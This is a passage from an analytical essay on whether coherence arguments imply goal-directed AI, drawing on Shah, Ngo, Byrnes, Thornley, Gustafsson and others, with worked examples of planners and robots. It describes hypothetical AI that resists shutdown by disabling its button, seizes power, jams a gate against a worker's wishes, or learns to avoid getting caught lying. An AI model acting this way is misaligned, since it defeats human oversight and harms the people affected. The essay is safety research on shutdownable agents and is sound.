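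Shah considers the reply that no intelligent system would twitch at random. He thinks one could in principle, if it predicted the world accurately but its predictions didn't influence its actions. He concedes that nobody would build such a system, but then the argument for danger rests on facts about what people build. He makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the error leads to a stubbed toe, not a disaster. The fear makes sense for the small, special class of functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what humans care about.

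Shah makes an exception for systems with a built-in objective. If an agent maximizes a utility function that it explicitly represents, he expects it to pursue goals most of the time, because an explicit function has to be relatively simple and simple functions are particularly likely to produce goals. This supports the view that a built-in objective settles the debate, but "most of the time" allows for simple objectives that don't produce goals.

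### States or whole histories

Shah's recipe requires that utility can attach to entire histories. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if we forbade this, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. By the standard of the money pump, she has wasted $150. But if utility attaches to histories, she may value a history that includes the trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer who flew to Paris and home again, when the customer just wanted to spend time in Paris.

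We can call the traveller incoherent only if we assume that her preferences concern states of the world at a given moment. In Ngo's definition of this kind of coherence, each state has a fixed value of its own, and its total utility is that value plus the expected utility of the best course of action from there. The agent must always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Under this definition, a traveller who goes around the loop when she could have stayed put for free is incoherent. But Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utility to be assigned to states instead of histories, and he knows of no compelling argument that advanced AI will care only about states.

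The restriction also rules out sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

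Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. Ngo's traveller comes home to San Francisco older and with new memories, so an observer can always say that she paid to reach a different state. In ordinary life we ignore such differences. If a man refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, although the second time he also remembers having refused. But an agent could care enormously about that memory without violating any theorem. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. In a later note he said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

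In a planner like LeCun's, the design settles the question Ngo leaves open, because the cost scores states and the encoder determines which differences between them count. If the encoder records location and money but not sunburn, being in San Francisco at the end of the loop differs from being there at the start only by $150. The design also limits which goals the engineers can express. If the cost adds up one term for each year, a book that goes unread for one year scores 999 out of 1,000, although its author would say she had failed. The engineers could add a record of missed years to the state, but then the machine would be trying to keep the record clean, which it could do by falsifying the record as well as by finding a reader.

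### The two parts of the argument

In a comment below Shah's essay, Yudkowsky objected that it misses how the coherence argument works. He gave another example of a money pump, in which an agent has circular preferences among fruits. He argued that training an AI in almost any environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles. He said evolution has done the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. He was not impressed by the reply that one could always describe such an agent as having a huge preference for having traded in circles.

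Byrnes answered that the argument needs two parts. The first must give a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. The second shows that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things, such as acquiring power and resisting shutdown. Shah's essay shows that the second part is not enough alone. An agent might, for example, want to avoid all foresight and act at random, and it could do so with perfect competence without troubling anyone.

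Byrnes accepted Yudkowsky's remark about training as a perfectly good candidate for part one. He added that companies already train AI on outcomes, especially when they reward a model for answers that a program can check. But he considered this a prediction about what developers will do rather than a coherence argument. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people had long used "coherence argument" for a wide range of arguments, some of which do imply goals.

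To show how much depends on part one, Byrnes imagined a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with, and they all want the prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Their market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. A critic replied that the jokers would soon run out of money and leave the market to more consistent traders. This argument about selection assumes that the game rewards money. Byrnes argues that, for AI, the dispute is about whether the agent will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

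### Caring only about how things turn out

Byrnes thinks an agent can care partly about outcomes and partly about other things. In 2025 he distinguished preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, which he calls consequentialist, from preferences that may depend on anything else, including what happens along the way. Preferences about the future make an agent both powerful and dangerous, because the best way to get something ambitious done is to want it done. Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to have some consequentialist preferences, but thinks it could have other kinds too.

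Byrnes considers several reasons to expect the future-directed preferences to take over. One is that agents that care only about results might outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI could care enough about results to prevent any rival from arising and still care about other things. He compares such an AI to a huge number of copies of von Neumann, who had other concerns, as all humans do. Another reason is that the future-directed preferences might crowd out the others inside a single mind. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, because people tend to imagine the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while looking for loopholes. He points out that a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all his intelligence into being one.

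One commenter defended the crowding-out argument by considering an AI that builds its successor. The commenter argued that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, but one that merely objects to committing murder itself has no particular reason to pass on that objection. Another commenter answered that people who value integrity would pass that value on if their employer asked them to. That seems right for people, but engineers would first need to know how to give a machine a value of that kind.

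In the same discussion, Byrnes gave a toy example of the difference. If an AI wants a certain person to end up with power, its best plan may be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over later. If it wants him to hold power continuously, that plan fails from the first day. In the notation of LeCun's slides, the first goal is a task cost on the final state s[T], and the second is a cost on each of s[1], …, s[T], where LeCun puts his guardrails.

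In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes asks how any system, including an artificial superintelligence (ASI), manages impressive feats, since random actions would almost never produce them. He finds only two explanations that work in practice. One is that the system imitates skilled people, which he thinks accounts for nearly all the abilities of today's language models. The other is that it searches for actions that bring about a desired future, as reinforcement learning agents and planners with a world model do. He thinks such a search makes innocent aims ruthless, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

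On this view, a system with a planner satisfies the first part of the argument. But the planner's search finds whatever scores well, so it finds plans to change the world only if changes in the world affect the score.

### One robot with three costs

Suppose a warehouse robot plans T steps ahead, and a worker is about to close a gate between it and a shelf 10 metres away. The engineers could give it any one of three costs:

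- distance at the end: how far s[T] is from the shelf;
- summed discomfort: IC(s[1]) + … + IC(s[T]), where IC is the intrinsic cost and penalizes strain and heat;
- deviation from a demonstration: |a[0] − d[0]| + … + |a[T−1] − d[T−1]|, where d[t] is the command that a human operator gave at step t when showing the robot the route.

The robot considers three plans, and its world model predicts these scores:

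| Plan | Distance at the end | Summed discomfort | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the demonstrated commands and stop at the closed gate | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Race ahead and jam the gate open | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Stay on the charging pad | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Each cost function favors a different plan. If the robot minimizes the distance at the end, it jams the gate. The score depends only on where the robot ends up, so the worker's wishes matter only if they affect that. This cost function supplies part one of the argument, at least for T steps. The robot arm controller V-JEPA 2-AC uses a cost function of this type.

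The robot that minimizes summed discomfort looks harmless because it stays on its pad, but its cost also depends on the state of the world at every step. If the worker were coming to remove the charging pad, and discomfort included a low battery, the robot would have a reason to stop him. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the robot looks. With T = 1, it would consider only the discomfort of the next moment. With a long horizon or a critic, it would accept some strain now to avoid a flat battery later. This cost therefore supplies part one to the extent that the planner looks ahead.

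The robot that minimizes deviation from the demonstration drives up to the closed gate because the operator's commands lead there. The score depends only on the commands in the plan, so neither the gate nor the worker can affect it. The robot doesn't need its world model, since it can reach a perfect score by setting a[t] = d[t] at every step. It is a more sensible-looking version of Shah's twitching robot, whose accurate predictions have no effect on its actions. It is also an exception to his expectation that an explicit, simple function will produce goals.

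A small change to the objective would remove this exception. If the engineers compared positions instead of commands, the objective would score how closely the robot matched the demonstration robot's position at each step. A closed gate would then worsen the robot's score, giving it a reason to keep the gate open. A written specification consisting only of "follow the demonstrated motion" fits both versions.

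LeCun's design adds cost terms together, so a robot could have all three costs at once. With equal weights, the demonstrated route scores 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, jamming the gate scores 11, and staying put scores 18, so the robot stops at the gate. If the engineers multiply the distance term by w, the demonstrated route scores 4w + 2 while jamming the gate still scores 11, so the robot jams the gate when w is above 2.25. This is a mixed concern for outcomes in Byrnes's sense, but it is fragile because changing a single weight can make the robot jam the gate.

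### A yardstick fixed in advance

Ronny Fernandez thought that Shah's argument was sound but missed a connection between utility and goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he notes that every object maximizes the function that assigns 1 to whatever the object brings about and 0 to everything else. The function is useless because nobody can specify it until the object has acted. He compares this to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

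Fernandez proposes to call a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximizer. It is usually easier to predict a chess program by asking how one would try to win than by working through its code by hand. But a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as well as a long program that models the whole world and works out which action the robot's peculiar utility function favors. Stated in terms of programs, his test is whether the shortest program that predicts the system's behavior does so by modeling the system as a maximizer. The choice of programming language can change the comparison only by a fixed amount.

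Shah replied that Fernandez's account proves too much if we use it to argue for danger, since many of his relatives find it easiest to treat a laptop as having goals, and the laptop isn't going to take over the world. But he found the account compatible with his own, because it moves the discussion from utility to goals. Another commenter objected that to apply the test we must first work out how the system behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it behaves dangerously. If we instead noticed that the system's structure resembles a maximizer's, the commenter added, we could reason from the structure itself.

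Engineers can predict a warehouse robot that deviates least from a demonstration by replaying the operator's commands. A recording won't predict a robot that minimizes its distance from the shelf, because that robot will take another route if a worker closes a different gate. Engineers can predict its route from the cost function and a map, whichever gate is closed.

Shah's construction works because the utility function can be chosen to fit the behavior, and a cost that engineers fix before the robot moves also removes that freedom. If Ngo's traveller has a built-in cost equal to the dollars she spends, plus 1,000 if she ends the day anywhere but San Francisco, then her loop costs 150 and staying at home costs 0. An observer can still write a utility function that values the tour, but it won't be hers, because her cost has no term for touring. If she takes the loop, she has failed to minimize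 her cost, so the claim that she always does so is false.

Evidence can therefore refute the claim that a system maximizes its objective, provided that engineers judge the system by its own predictions. If the traveller's world model had wrongly told her that the trains were free and that staying at home cost $10, her choice would reflect a false belief. Engineers can test whether a planner minimizes its cost by running its world model and cost function on plans that its search never tried. If one of those plans has a lower predicted cost than the plan the robot carried out, the robot did not minimize its cost. They can also test an amortized policy against the predicted cost, although the policy never computes it.

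This test is stricter than coherence. A robot fails it if it always takes the shortest route to the wrong shelf even though its own model gives the right shelf a better score. The robot's choices are still coherent, because they fit a utility function that values the wrong shelf. Failing the test therefore shows that the system doesn't maximize the objective its makers wrote, but the system may still maximize another.

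The test also works only if the standard doesn't change. LeCun's design gives an engineer several possible standards for judging a day's behavior. If she sees the robot drive in a circle and then picks a standard that scores the circle well, she is fitting the function to the behavior, as Shah's observer does with the twitching robot, though she has fewer functions to choose from. The claim can be refuted only if, before the robot sets off, she chooses the cost, the weights, the encoder version and the period over which she will add up the cost.

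## The view that coherence is a design choice

Engineers who add all of a robot's costs into one number make its preferences complete. If no theorem shows that a capable machine must rank all its options, they are free to design one that doesn't. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, provided a basis for this view in 2023, when he argued that there are no coherence theorems.

### Thornley's search for a theorem

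A coherence theorem, in Thornley's sense, would prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit the maximization of expected utility. Writers on AI safety often state that such theorems exist, so he checked the ones they cite. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't qualify because they aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can sell a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. But these arguments, like Cox's theorem, restrict only beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey those laws may still have incoherent preferences.

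That leaves Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky refers his readers to. It does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have such preferences. Omohundro had claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding exploitation alone. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so mistook a ban on circular preferences for Transitivity. An agent can avoid every circle by having no preference between many of its options.

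Completeness therefore needs its own argument, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the most careful attempt in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He offers money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and what he describes as almost a money pump for Continuity. Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so they rest on an unsupported assumption if the argument for Completeness fails.

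The person torn between law and music, whom a small pay rise doesn't sway, has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. In his example, someone can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still be undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. The gap remains even if she is forced to pick, since she can pick arbitrarily. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which small sweeteners like these show that preferences are incomplete. A machine that doesn't respond to a sweetener may have a gap, or it may have no gap and violate one of those conditions instead.

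In the standard money pump against gaps, an agent has the egg and can keep it or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It may move on because it has no preference between the egg and the album, and it may then take the egg minus a dollar because it has no preference between that and the album. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing. But the pump is non-forcing, because at each step the agent could just as well have chosen the other option. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already refused. An agent that follows this rule and has passed up the egg will take the album rather than the egg minus a dollar.

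He also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has refused A and now faces B and C. To make the agent act against its preferences, the rule would have to exclude B as worse than A and leave the agent with C, which it likes less than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw both options would never have refused A.

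### A quarrel over words

Many readers on the forums where Thornley posted this complained about his definition. One offered a small theorem about an agent that names a price for switching between any two states of the world. If no series of switches returns the agent to its starting state at a net loss, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic had already acknowledged that it assumes Completeness, since an agent that names a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. He also agreed that nobody can make the case for danger from AI with coherence theorems alone.

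Others preferred a looser definition, under which any proof that links avoiding some kind of self-harm to some kind of consistency is a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that many theorems meet this definition, though none meet his, but they don't establish that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. He seems right about that, even if readers had reason to dislike the slogan "there are no coherence theorems."

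Two objections had more substance. One commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behavior, and that an agent that always respects its past refusals will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Another asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that steers the future, doesn't fit expected utility theory and still avoids dominated strategies.

### A planner with two costs

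If engineers can impose a complete ranking by adding all the costs together, they can impose an incomplete one by leaving the sum out. Imagine a delivery robot that keeps two scores for each plan, as the robot with separate numbers for battery use and collision risk did. Here the scores are the hours the plan takes and the damage it does, and the robot never trades one off against the other. It has three plans:

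| Plan | Hours | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| A-minus | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 1 |

The robot prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them.

The robot sets off on A. At a junction it can switch to B, and since it prefers neither, it picks at random and switches. Further on, a side road leads back to the first route, for a total of three hours (A-minus). A planner that starts afresh at each junction compares only B and A-minus, again has no preference, and may switch again. If it does, the trip takes three hours with 5 units of damage, when staying on A would have taken two hours with the same damage. A planner that recorded the options it had turned down would exclude A-minus as worse than A and stay on B.

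Although the two planners have identical preferences, only the one with a memory is immune to being led from A to A-minus. A planner that scores options by adding hours to w times damage doesn't need a memory. A-minus takes an hour longer than A whatever the value of w, so this planner will never switch from A to an option it scores as no worse and then from that option to A-minus.

The short-term memory in LeCun's design could store refused plans and their costs, but the engineers would still have to write the rule and decide what counts as a refusal. A search may reject thousands of plans at every step, though the memory only needs to keep those that no other refused plan beats. The stored costs are also predictions, so they have to be updated as the world model learns. If the robot learns that a bridge on route A had collapsed and that A would have taken nine hours, it has no reason to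 reject A-minus for being an hour slower than A once seemed. Thornley's proof doesn't deal with such updates, since he assumes that the agent knows its future options in advance.

### The forcing money pump

Gustafsson accepts that the pump in which the robot goes from A to B to A-minus is non-forcing, but he rejects a rule that depends on past refusals. At the second junction, A is no longer available, and he writes that the robot's earlier refusal of it is "just a sunk cost". He holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

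If there was nothing wrong with the second choice, he reasons, the mistake was to leave A. Doing so could lead to something worse than A and to nothing better, so a rational agent with gaps should take the precaution of staying. This blocks the pump. He then designs another that turns the precaution against the agent. For the delivery robot, it would consist of four stops:

1. Take A-minus (3 hours, 5 damage) or go on.
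2. Take an even slower version of the same route (4, 5) or go on.
3. Take B (6, 1) or go on.
4. Take a slower version of B (7, 1) or take A (2, 5).

The robot reasons backwards. At stop 4 it has no preference between its options, so it might take either. At stop 3 it therefore takes B, because going on risks the slower B and offers nothing it prefers to B. At stop 2 it therefore chooses between (4, 5) and B, and it might take either. At stop 1 it takes A-minus, because going on risks (4, 5) and offers nothing it prefers to A-minus. It could have had A by driving past three stops, but the precaution never allowed it to do so.

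Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument, and critics have objected to the precaution in particular. One commenter wrote that an agent has no reason to avoid stop 4 if it can avoid the bad option when it gets there. A planner that compares whole routes through all four stops would not accept A-minus at the first, because A is better and remains available to the end. But if it makes a new plan at every stop, it may drive on toward A and then pick the slower B after passing up the faster one. A record of refusals would also prevent this.

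Gustafsson asks whether rational agents must have complete preferences, while Thornley asks whether advanced machines will have them. Separability may be a requirement of reason, and Gustafsson defends it at length against people who think agents can escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. But whether a machine satisfies separability depends on its code. A planner that starts afresh at each step satisfies it, and one that consults a list of options it has turned down does not.

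### Whether the gaps last

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) makes the idea of remembering refusals precise. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not beaten earlier by another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds when the agent knows what each choice leads to and, with some restrictions, when outcomes depend partly on chance. If the agent also reasons backwards from later choices, the result holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Reasoning backwards without the memory condition isn't enough to guarantee this.

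Under such rules, each choice an agent makes might fill in a gap in its preferences, until it behaves like an agent with a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling and responds with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the water, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to pick the hay. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the first moment and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for agents that keep discovering new options. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

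The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once thought agents with gaps were perfectly sound, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) treat a gap as the result of a committee in which any member can veto a change. The delivery robot fits this description, with one member who counts hours and another who counts damage. The first vetoes a switch from A-minus to B, and the second vetoes a switch from B to A.

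Suppose that in 100 runs with random offers, the robot ends 30 times with A-minus, 40 times with B and 30 times with A. The members could agree in advance to waive some vetoes, so that the robot takes B instead of A-minus in 10 runs and A instead of B in 10 others. It would then end 20 times with A-minus, 40 times with B and 40 times with A. Total damage stays at 340, and total hours fall from 390 to 380. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like this has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete ranking.

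They present this argument as intuitive, not rigorous. It requires that the members expect the same offers and that something can change the comparison rule, such as a training process, a designer or a machine that edits itself. Engineers could keep the rule fixed, but a capable machine would then have to keep passing up hours it could gain.

Gaps also raise the question of how to compare gambles. Suppose the robot compares them by average hours and average damage, and is offered a plan C that takes five hours and does 4 damage. It has no preference between C and A, or between C and B. But a coin flip between A and B averages four hours and 3 damage, which beats C on both scores, so the robot prefers the flip to C even though it prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates a principle called Negative Dominance, under which one gamble can be better than another only if some result of the first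 is better than some result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, given a rich enough set of options and some weak background assumptions, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. Under those conditions, an engineer who builds in gaps has to give up one of the two. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in the ranking of lives, but allows that people who believe in such gaps will most naturally give up the principle.

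### Guardrails and the other axioms

Engineers who want a guardrail that no task can outweigh will give up a different axiom. Suppose a robot always picks the plan with the lowest probability of injuring someone, and considers its task only to break ties. This lexical priority works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The robot's ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Independence, but it violates Continuity.

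Let L be a delivered parcel and nobody hurt, M an undelivered parcel and nobody hurt, and N an injury. The robot prefers L to M and M to N. Continuity requires that the robot prefer a gamble between L and N to M if L is likely enough. But the robot rejects any gamble that carries a chance of injury, even one in a billion. No single utility function can represent these preferences. If the engineers instead gave L a value of 1, M a value of 0 and N a value of −1,000, the robot would accept any gamble with an injury risk below one in 1,001.

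Since Gustafsson finds no full money pump for Continuity, a strict priority of this kind may be hard to exploit. In practice, though, every trip carries some risk, and two trips almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the robot's task would hardly ever affect its choice, and it would probably never leave the depot.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) suggests that an agent round the expected number of serious violations, such as killings, from each act to the nearest multiple of some unit. The agent compares acts on the rounded figure and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. With a unit of 0.1, a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the agent may drive to the supermarket. A 1% risk of killing a billion people comes to 10 million expected deaths, which does not round to zero.

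An agent that rounds small risks down to zero violates Independence. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will result in many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He should not pull the trigger if he knows that the chamber is loaded, nor if he knows that it is empty. But he knows only that the risk is 1%, which rounds to zero, so he should pull for the sake of the lives he might save.

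Engineers often limit risk directly with a chance constraint, which requires the planner to pick the plan with the best task score among those that keep the probability of a bad result below some figure. Suppose the limit is 5%. Route X carries a 4% risk and has a better task score than route Y, which carries none, so the robot prefers X. Now suppose a dispatcher flips a coin. On heads the robot must take route Z, which has an 8% risk, and on tails it takes X or Y. With X, the total risk is half of 8% plus half of 4%, or 6%, which is over the limit. With Y it is 4%, which is within it, so the robot now prefers Y. Mixing both routes with Z in the same proportion has reversed its preference, which violates Independence.

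A trader could exploit this, much as he exploited the Allais subject. Suppose the dispatcher has already assigned X to tails, and each change to the assignment delays the robot by a minute. Before the flip, the robot accepts the delay to change X to Y, because the current plan is over the limit. If the coin lands tails, the risk ahead on X is only 4%, so the robot accepts another delay to change back. It ends up on its original route, two minutes later than if it had changed nothing.

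Barrington answers worries about exploitation by arguing that an agent with absolute duties doesn't judge acts by their results alone, so it isn't worse off by its own standards when it turns down a valuable result. That covers a robot that refuses a profitable route at 6% risk, but not the two lost minutes, which didn't reduce risk. Memory would help here too. A planner that measured risk from the start of the job would still count the 4% that the coin flip exposed it to, calculate that X adds 2%, and stay with Y. Barrington similarly proposes that when an agent splits one forbidden act into many small risks, the rounding should become finer as the agent uses up its allowance.

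He also gives two ways to train such an agent, and argues that neither would push it toward maximizing expected value. Trainers could punish it for taking an excessive risk even when the gamble succeeds, for instance when it prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient recovers. Or they could train a maximizer that can act only through a separate vetoer, which blocks unacceptable risks. In both cases, the agent gains nothing by breaking the constraint. Barrington concedes that it would still have a motive to look for loopholes, so both methods depend on how well the engineers describe what they want to forbid.

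### Agents built to accept shutdown

Thornley wants to make deliberate use of gaps in an agent's preferences. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to specify an agent that would let people switch it off. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences. A useful agent with complete preferences will usually care whether someone presses its shutdown button. Even if its designers make it exactly indifferent, a small extra benefit on one side will give it a reason to block the button or to press it.

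Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences between two courses of events only if it would run for the same length of time in both. It should have a gap between a shorter and a longer run, meaning that it prefers neither, even if one is made slightly better. Consider a robot that collects coins, with an even chance that someone will press a button that shuts it down after one hour instead of two. If it leaves the button alone, it will have 3 coins after one hour or 8 after two. It can also spend one coin to disable the button and be sure of two hours. A robot that maximizes expected coins disables the button, because 7 coins is more than the average of 5.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Disabling the button leaves it with 2 coins instead of 3 if the run lasts one hour, and 7 instead of 8 if it lasts two, so it leaves the button alone.

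These are two scores that the agent never trades off, like hours and damage. The protection lasts only as long as resisting leaves the robot worse off at every length. If the robot could disable the button without losing anything, it would have no reason either way, and if disabling it brought in coins, it would do so. The commenter who disagreed with Petersen about trammelling had a related fear that an agent might first pick arbitrarily between a plan in which someone presses the button and a plan in which nobody does, and then stop people from interfering with the plan it picked.

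In 2024, Thornley and several colleagues reported an early experiment in which they trained simple agents to collect coins in small simulated grids with a button that delayed shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to pick the length more or less at random. A longer run could bring in more coins, so picking at random meant ignoring a sweetener, as an agent with a gap would. The agents got this gap from their training reward and had no planner that compared costs. In a Mode-2 planner, engineers could write the same gap directly into the rule that compares plans.

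## How cost-minimizing planners depart from expected utility

An engineer who installs an absolute guardrail or a risk limit gives up an axiom on purpose. A planner can also depart from expected utility when its makers only wanted it to minimize a cost. Even if the cost function scores every state exactly as they wish and the search always finds the plan with the lowest total cost, the planner can minimize the wrong quantity if its world model predicts a single future when several are possible. It may also keep abandoning its own plans if it looks only a few steps ahead.

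### The cost of an average

Suppose a robot on a straight track has a cost equal to the square of its distance from 0. One plan leaves it at 1 for certain, with a cost of 1. Another leaves it at +3 or −3 depending on a coin flip, with a cost of 9 either way. If the world model outputs the average next state and the planner scores that, the second plan gets a score of 0, because the average of +3 and −3 is 0, and the robot chooses it. This choice is dominated under the robot's own cost function, since its cost is 9 however the coin lands and the first plan's cost is 1.

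An expected-utility maximizer works out the cost of each possible result and then averages the costs. This planner averages the results and then works out the cost. If s is the uncertain state and E stands for the probability-weighted average, the first minimizes E[C(s)] and the second minimizes C(E[s]). For the squared distance,

E[s²] = (E[s])² + Var(s),

where Var(s), the variance, is the average squared distance between the result and its own average. The planner leaves out the variance, which for the coin flip is the whole 9. With the absolute distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses, the flip would really cost 3 and would still score 0. The two calculations agree for every gamble only if the cost is a straight-line function of the state. A distance to a goal is not, because it rises on both sides.

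The planner also violates Independence. Between a certain +3 and a certain −2.9 it prefers −2.9, which is slightly closer to 0. Mixing each of them half and half with −3 gives these figures:

| Option | Planner's score | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| +3 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| −2.9 for certain | 8.41 | 8.41 |
| Even chance of +3 or −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Even chance of −2.9 or −3 | 8.7025 | 8.705 |

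The planner now prefers the mixture that contains +3, although the order of the true averages hasn't changed. It satisfies the other three axioms because it gives each gamble one number, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. But there is no way to assign a cost to each landing place so that the average costs rank the gambles as the planner does.

The trader who took two cents from the Allais subject could therefore profit here too. Suppose a coin flip will put the robot at −3 on heads and at the position set by a switch on tails. The switch starts at −2.9, and each change of setting adds 0.1 to the robot's cost. Before the flip, the robot pays to move the switch to +3, which lowers its score from 8.7025 to 0.1. If the coin lands tails, the robot pays again to move the switch back, because ending at −2.9 costs 8.51 including the fee, while ending at +3 costs 9.

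### A false belief or an inconsistent one

This planner's beliefs are incoherent if its world model can take the coin into account. Suppose an engineer can give the model the result of the flip. It predicts +3 given heads, −3 given tails, and 0 when it isn't given the result. No assignment of probabilities fits all three predictions, because the first two imply that the robot never lands at 0. If the model can't take the coin into account, it is fair to say that the planner minimizes expected cost and merely has a false belief that the robot will land at 0.

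*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tests planners on a world model that predicts several futures, each with a probability and a spread, so a planner can estimate expected cost. A simulated robot has to get past an obstacle, and the same action from the same state can send it above or below, depending on hidden chance. Huang ran two planners on one trained model with the same candidate actions. One scored the average of the predicted twelve-step paths, and the other averaged the cost over sampled paths. The first collided in 55.6% of runs and the second in 0.25%. In one example Huang illustrates, the average path cleared the obstacle while one of the real paths ran into it.

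He also tested planners that averaged their costs correctly over less accurate forecasts. When the world model could represent only a single bell curve, the robot never collided, but its routes were about 25% longer, because the curve gave probability to the region between the two real paths. When the model kept both paths but no spread around them, the robot collided in 6% of runs. Both problems came from false beliefs, so a better model would reduce them, but it would not have helped the planner that scored the average path.

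Huang built the branching into his simulator and gave the models the robot's state directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure. In a separate test, the single bell curve was as accurate as his mixture when the two possible futures were very close together. Scoring the average causes problems when the futures are far apart and the cost function scores them differently from the outcomes between them.

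### Which planners predict a single future

As proposed, LeCun's design avoids this departure. In Meta AI's summary, the predictor may take an extra variable as input, and different values of that variable can produce different futures. Most of the systems built so far omit the variable. Their world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict abstract states instead of pixels. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) describes latent world models of this type as "deterministic by design". *Branch-JEPA* (2026) finds that most JEPA predictors return a single future, and *VJEPA* (2026) attributes their lack of explicit uncertainty to how engineers train them.

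Training on squared error pushes a predictor toward the average outcome. If the same situation leads to +3 half the time and −3 half the time, a prediction x has an average squared error of x² + 9, which is smallest at x = 0. The average may also be an artifact of the training data. Feng and colleagues imagine a robot looking for a fridge that is out of view. If the fridge was usually on the right in training, a deterministic model predicts that it is on the right even when it is on the left.

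Planners outside the JEPA family differ in whether their world models predict one future or several for each action. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe a controller whose world model predicts one next state for each action, as JEPA planners do. But Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that many world models sample their latent states and so generate varied futures.

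One argument for predicting a single abstract state is that an encoder can discard unpredictable details that don't affect the task, and averaging over them does no harm. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports supporting evidence from a simulated point moving in two dimensions. Planning on predicted abstract states held up better than planning on predicted observations as noise and the number of planning steps increased, and the gap was widest at 25 steps. But an encoder can't discard a pedestrian's unpredictable choice of which way to step, because the robot's cost depends on it.

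### Sampled futures

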